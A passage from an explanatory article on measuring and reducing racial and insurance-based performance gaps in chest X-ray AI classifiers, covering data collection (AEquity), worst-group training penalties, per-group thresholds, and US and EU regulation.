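Other sources are less strict. Al Noman and colleagues used MIMIC records, so they could publish cells with five deaths. Under the All of Us rule, the auditor can still list the cell, write "20 or fewer positives" and give the verdict "too few data". This tells readers that the group exists and its result is missing, though they can't pool that group's data with other results. The programme can grant exceptions, and an auditor who expects to need one should ask before starting.

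### Collecting more data from the right group

If the report shows a gap, training on more patients from the badly served group isn't always the best remedy, and labelled X-rays are expensive. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) introduces AEquity, a method for deciding from a small pilot sample whose images to add.

AEquity measures how hard a group's images are to learn from. It keeps the early layers of a classifier fixed and attaches an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. It trains the autoencoder on increasing numbers of images that come from one group and share one finding, then estimates how many images learning requires from how the error falls. The estimate is on a logarithmic scale, so each extra unit means twice as many images.

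The developer then repeats the measurement on both groups combined. If the combined set is easier to learn than either group alone, the groups are similar and one was merely undersampled, so the developer should add equal numbers of images from both. If the combined set is harder to learn, the developer should add images only from the group with the higher measured value.

The team tried this on public chest X-rays, with a pilot sample of 512 Black and 512 White patients. They collected data by choosing existing images for a training set of 30,000, without recruiting new patients. The table gives the AUC for five of the nine findings, before and after the team used AEquity to choose the mix of images.

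| Finding | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | Reported cut in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 91% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 60% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 60% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 49% |
| Consolidation | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 29% |

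The results for atelectasis and edema are what a hospital would hope for. For pneumonia, the gap shrank because the classifier got worse for White patients and stayed the same for Black patients. For consolidation, it got worse for both groups. Measured by how much the gap shrank, pneumonia still looks like a bigger success than atelectasis, where the classifier improved for Black patients.

This network was also weak, with an AUC of only 0.64 for pleural effusion. A larger network reached 0.92, and AEquity helped much less there. For four of the nine findings, it recommended leaving the mix of patients unchanged. For the other five, the AUC for Black patients rose by at most 0.013 in three and fell by about 0.007 in two.

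The AEquity team also compared Black patients on Medicaid with White patients, which makes this one of the few imaging studies to test a remedy on a combined group. The team reports that the gap in the false negative rate fell by 33.3 percent, or 0.188, which implies a gap of about 0.56 before the remedy and 0.38 after. These would be enormous as absolute differences, so they make more sense as relative gaps, in which case the false negative rate for Black patients on Medicaid was 56 percent higher than for White patients at first and 38 percent higher afterwards.

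The study's other numbers fit that reading. A gap measured in percentage points must shrink equally for sensitivity and the miss rate. The study reports cuts of 14.4 percent for sensitivity and 33.3 percent for the miss rate, which is possible only if the gaps are relative or one of the numbers is wrong. Its AUC gaps look relative too. The original gap for edema is given as 5.0, but AUCs that round to 0.75 and 0.72 can't be more than 4 points apart. Elsewhere the article describes the 33.3 percent as a fall in the miss rate itself, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

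Its precision is also doubtful. The interval of 26.6 to 40 percent comes from resampling the training images 50 times and testing on the same held-out patients each time, so it omits the uncertainty from which patients happened to be in the test set. The pilot's 1,024 images were 3 percent of the available data. If the test set was a tenth of the available data, it had about 3,400 images, and at the MIMIC-CXR share estimated earlier, roughly 60 would come from Black patients on Medicaid. For a finding with 3 percent prevalence, about two of those images would be positive.

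The auditor needs any new positive cases from a small group for testing, but the developer wants them for training. Cross-fitting lets both use them during development, but the final check on the released classifier must use patients whose data played no part in its development. Hospitals also have to persuade people to share their records, and the AEquity article warns that targeted collection from minority groups raises ethical concerns because of a long history of mistrust.

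### Penalising the worst group during training

A developer who can't get more data can change how the classifier learns, for example by retraining its last layer on balanced groups. In *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) instead add a penalty that focuses on whichever group is doing worst at that point in training.

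Training proceeds in batches of 64 images. In each batch, the method looks at the positives and finds the group with the lowest average score, which is the one most at risk of missed disease. It then checks whether that group's positives score above the negatives in the batch:

penalty = max(0, log Σ e^(score of each negative) + log Σ e^(−score of each positive in the worst group))

The scores are the network's raw outputs, before it converts them to a scale from 0 to 1. The first logarithm is close to the highest score among the negatives, and the second is close to minus the lowest score among the group's positives. If two negatives score −1 and 1 and the group's only positive scores 0.5, the penalty is 1.13 − 0.5 = 0.63. If the positive scores 2, the total is below zero, so there is no penalty. A mirror-image term picks out the group whose negatives score highest, to reduce false alarms.

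The team tested this on 82,282 MIMIC-CXR images from patients with pleural effusion, an enlarged heart or atelectasis. Its disparity measure uses ratios, so it isn't comparable with the equalized odds difference:

disparity = 1 − ½ × (lowest / highest sensitivity + lowest / highest false positive rate)

With sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.60 and false positive rates of 0.10 and 0.08, the disparity is 1 − ½ × (0.75 + 0.80) = 0.225. Because the measure uses ratios, a small difference between low false positive rates can increase it substantially. False positive rates of 1 and 2 percent add 0.25 to the disparity, as much as sensitivities of 0.40 and 0.80 would.

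| Training method | Age | Race | Sex | Average | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.335 | 0.316 | 0.112 | 0.254 | – |
| Adversarial | 0.216 | 0.203 | 0.044 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| Worst-group penalty | 0.153 | 0.174 | 0.054 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

The penalty halved the average disparity relative to standard training, with little loss of AUC. Of the five alternatives, the adversarial method came closest to the penalty. It trains the network to make patients' attributes hard for a second network to predict. The penalty's advantage over this method is less certain, because the difference for race is only 0.029 and the standard errors are 0.042 and 0.054. Those errors measure variation across only six training runs and leave out variation from the choice of test patients.

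The title calls the method "multi-attribute", but each group is defined by a single attribute. The method compares women, Black patients and older patients in one pool, and the average in the table is the mean of three separate results. Kurian and colleagues suggest that the penalty should also help combined groups, since the positive cases with the lowest scores may belong to several groups at once, but they don't report a disparity for any combination.

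Applying the penalty directly to cells would run into the same shortage of positives per batch as in the eight-group audit. Even for a finding with 20 percent prevalence, only about one in five batches of 64 would contain a positive from a Black patient on Medicaid, and the penalty would not cover that cell in the other batches.

Some methods train on combined groups. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) searches all combinations of attribute values for the one the classifier treats most unequally, and trains simple, interpretable classifiers that are certified as fair by an intersectional measure. Exact searches of this kind suit small models much better than image networks with millions of weights. A certificate can't remove sampling error, so a classifier that is fair to the five positive cases in a combined group may not be fair to the next five.

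### A separate threshold for each group

Changing thresholds takes far less work than retraining. If the classifier gives one group's positives lower scores, the hospital can lower the threshold for flagging that group's X-rays. With one threshold per finding, a classifier for 14 findings has 14 thresholds, compared with 28 if two racial groups have separate thresholds and 112 if eight intersectional groups do.

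A threshold set separately for each group depends on fewer patients than a shared one. Suppose a developer wants a sensitivity of 0.80 in a group with five positives and sets the threshold just low enough to catch four of them. Thresholds set this way will average a sensitivity of only 0.67 on future patients, and the sensitivity of any one of them could plausibly be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.95. With 100 positives, the plausible range narrows to about 0.71 to 0.87. A threshold set on five positives could easily leave the group worse off than the shared threshold did.

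When a cell has too few patients with the finding to set a reliable threshold, the developer can use patients without the finding, who are far more numerous. In a cell with 600 negatives, a threshold chosen for a 10 percent false positive rate will give an actual rate of about 8 to 12 percent. This closes a sensitivity gap caused by shifted scores, but not one caused by poorer discrimination. Another compromise is to make one adjustment per attribute instead of one per cell. This reduces eight thresholds per finding to four numbers, but it can't correct harm specific to a combination of attributes.

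Using race, insurance and neighbourhood to decide which X-rays to flag creates problems that more data won't solve. The hospital has to know these details before it reads the X-ray, and emergency patients often have incomplete records. Two patients with identical images could get different results. A patient who loses private insurance and moves to Medicaid could be newly flagged with no change in their lungs. Some patients will object to any rule that uses their race, even one meant to help them.

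### Equality by making care worse

Any of these methods can shrink a gap by serving the better-off group worse, as happened with pneumonia in the AEquity experiment. Philosophers call the argument against this the levelling-down objection, which is that there is nothing good about equality if some people lose and nobody gains. The objection is hard to answer when the loss is a missed diagnosis of lung disease.

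One reply is that the objection is weaker where care is rationed. If radiologists can fast-track only 100 X-rays a day, moving five patients from a neglected group up the queue pushes five others down. Whether that is worth it depends on who those five others are. If they were all flagged by mistake, nobody is harmed.

Another response is to design the remedy around the group with the worst results instead of the gap between groups. Kurian and colleagues use a penalty that isn't reduced by lowering the scores of other groups' positive cases, but this doesn't guarantee that no group will do worse. They write that their method avoids improving fairness for some groups at the expense of others, but readers can't check this because the results give ratios and the overall AUC, not each group's sensitivity.

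The most direct safeguard is to report sensitivity and the false positive rate for every cell before and after the change. Since both versions of the classifier read the same images, the auditor can count the patients on whom they disagree, which takes less data than comparing two separate groups. If the old version flags 36 of a cell's 60 positives and the new one flags 45, a test that treats them as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.08. But if the new version catches 12 patients the old one missed and misses 3 the old one caught, a paired test gives 0.035.

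That comparison needs new patients if the developer chose the cell because it had the worst result. A cell that ranked last partly by chance will usually do better next time even if the classifier is unchanged, and the developer will wrongly attribute that improvement to the fix.

### What regulators ask for

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The draft recommends that companies plan subgroup analyses before the study, generally by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, site and equipment. Every performance estimate should have a confidence interval that accounts for repeated measurements of the same patient, and the analysis should cover each threshold if a device has several. The draft also suggests that testing at three or more US sites in different regions may be appropriate, so results from MIMIC-CXR's single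 hospital would usually not be enough.

Under the draft, a company needs a statistically powered sample of a subgroup only if it makes a specific claim about that subgroup's results. Otherwise it should include "reasonable numbers", for which the draft sets no minimum. A company that says nothing about Black patients can meet this recommendation with a subgroup too small to reveal a serious gap. The draft's list of characteristics omits insurance and income, and presents the others one at a time.

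The draft is stricter about known problems. It warns that telling users about a significant risk to a subgroup may not be enough to control that risk, so a company that finds a large gap for one subgroup can't rely on disclosing it in the label alone.

None of this is binding, and the guidance was slow to become final. An FDA agenda from early 2026 still had the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

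A rule that the US health department finalised in 2024 bars hospitals that receive federal money from discriminating through patient care decision support tools, which include image classifiers. These hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A classifier whose only input is the X-ray may not count as using race, but one with separate thresholds for racial groups clearly does. Using separate thresholds to close a performance gap between groups could therefore attract more scrutiny than the gap itself. The rule doesn't treat insurance or income as protected characteristics, and it doesn't prescribe an error measure or sample size.

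The European Union's AI Act treats most AI in medical devices as high-risk. Developers must use sufficiently representative data, examine it for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and, where appropriate, tell users how the system performs for specific groups. The Act sets no minimum number of patients per group, and these duties don't apply to medical devices before August 2027. The Act lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they can't detect or correct bias any other way, which matters because auditors in Europe often have no record of race.

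STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, published voluntary recommendations in 2024 that start earlier, with the dataset. The project asks dataset creators to document who is in the data, who is missing and how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity. It asks developers to name in advance the groups that might be at risk and to report how their system performs for those groups. With this kind of dataset documentation, auditors of older MIMIC versions would know who is in the "Other" insurance group.
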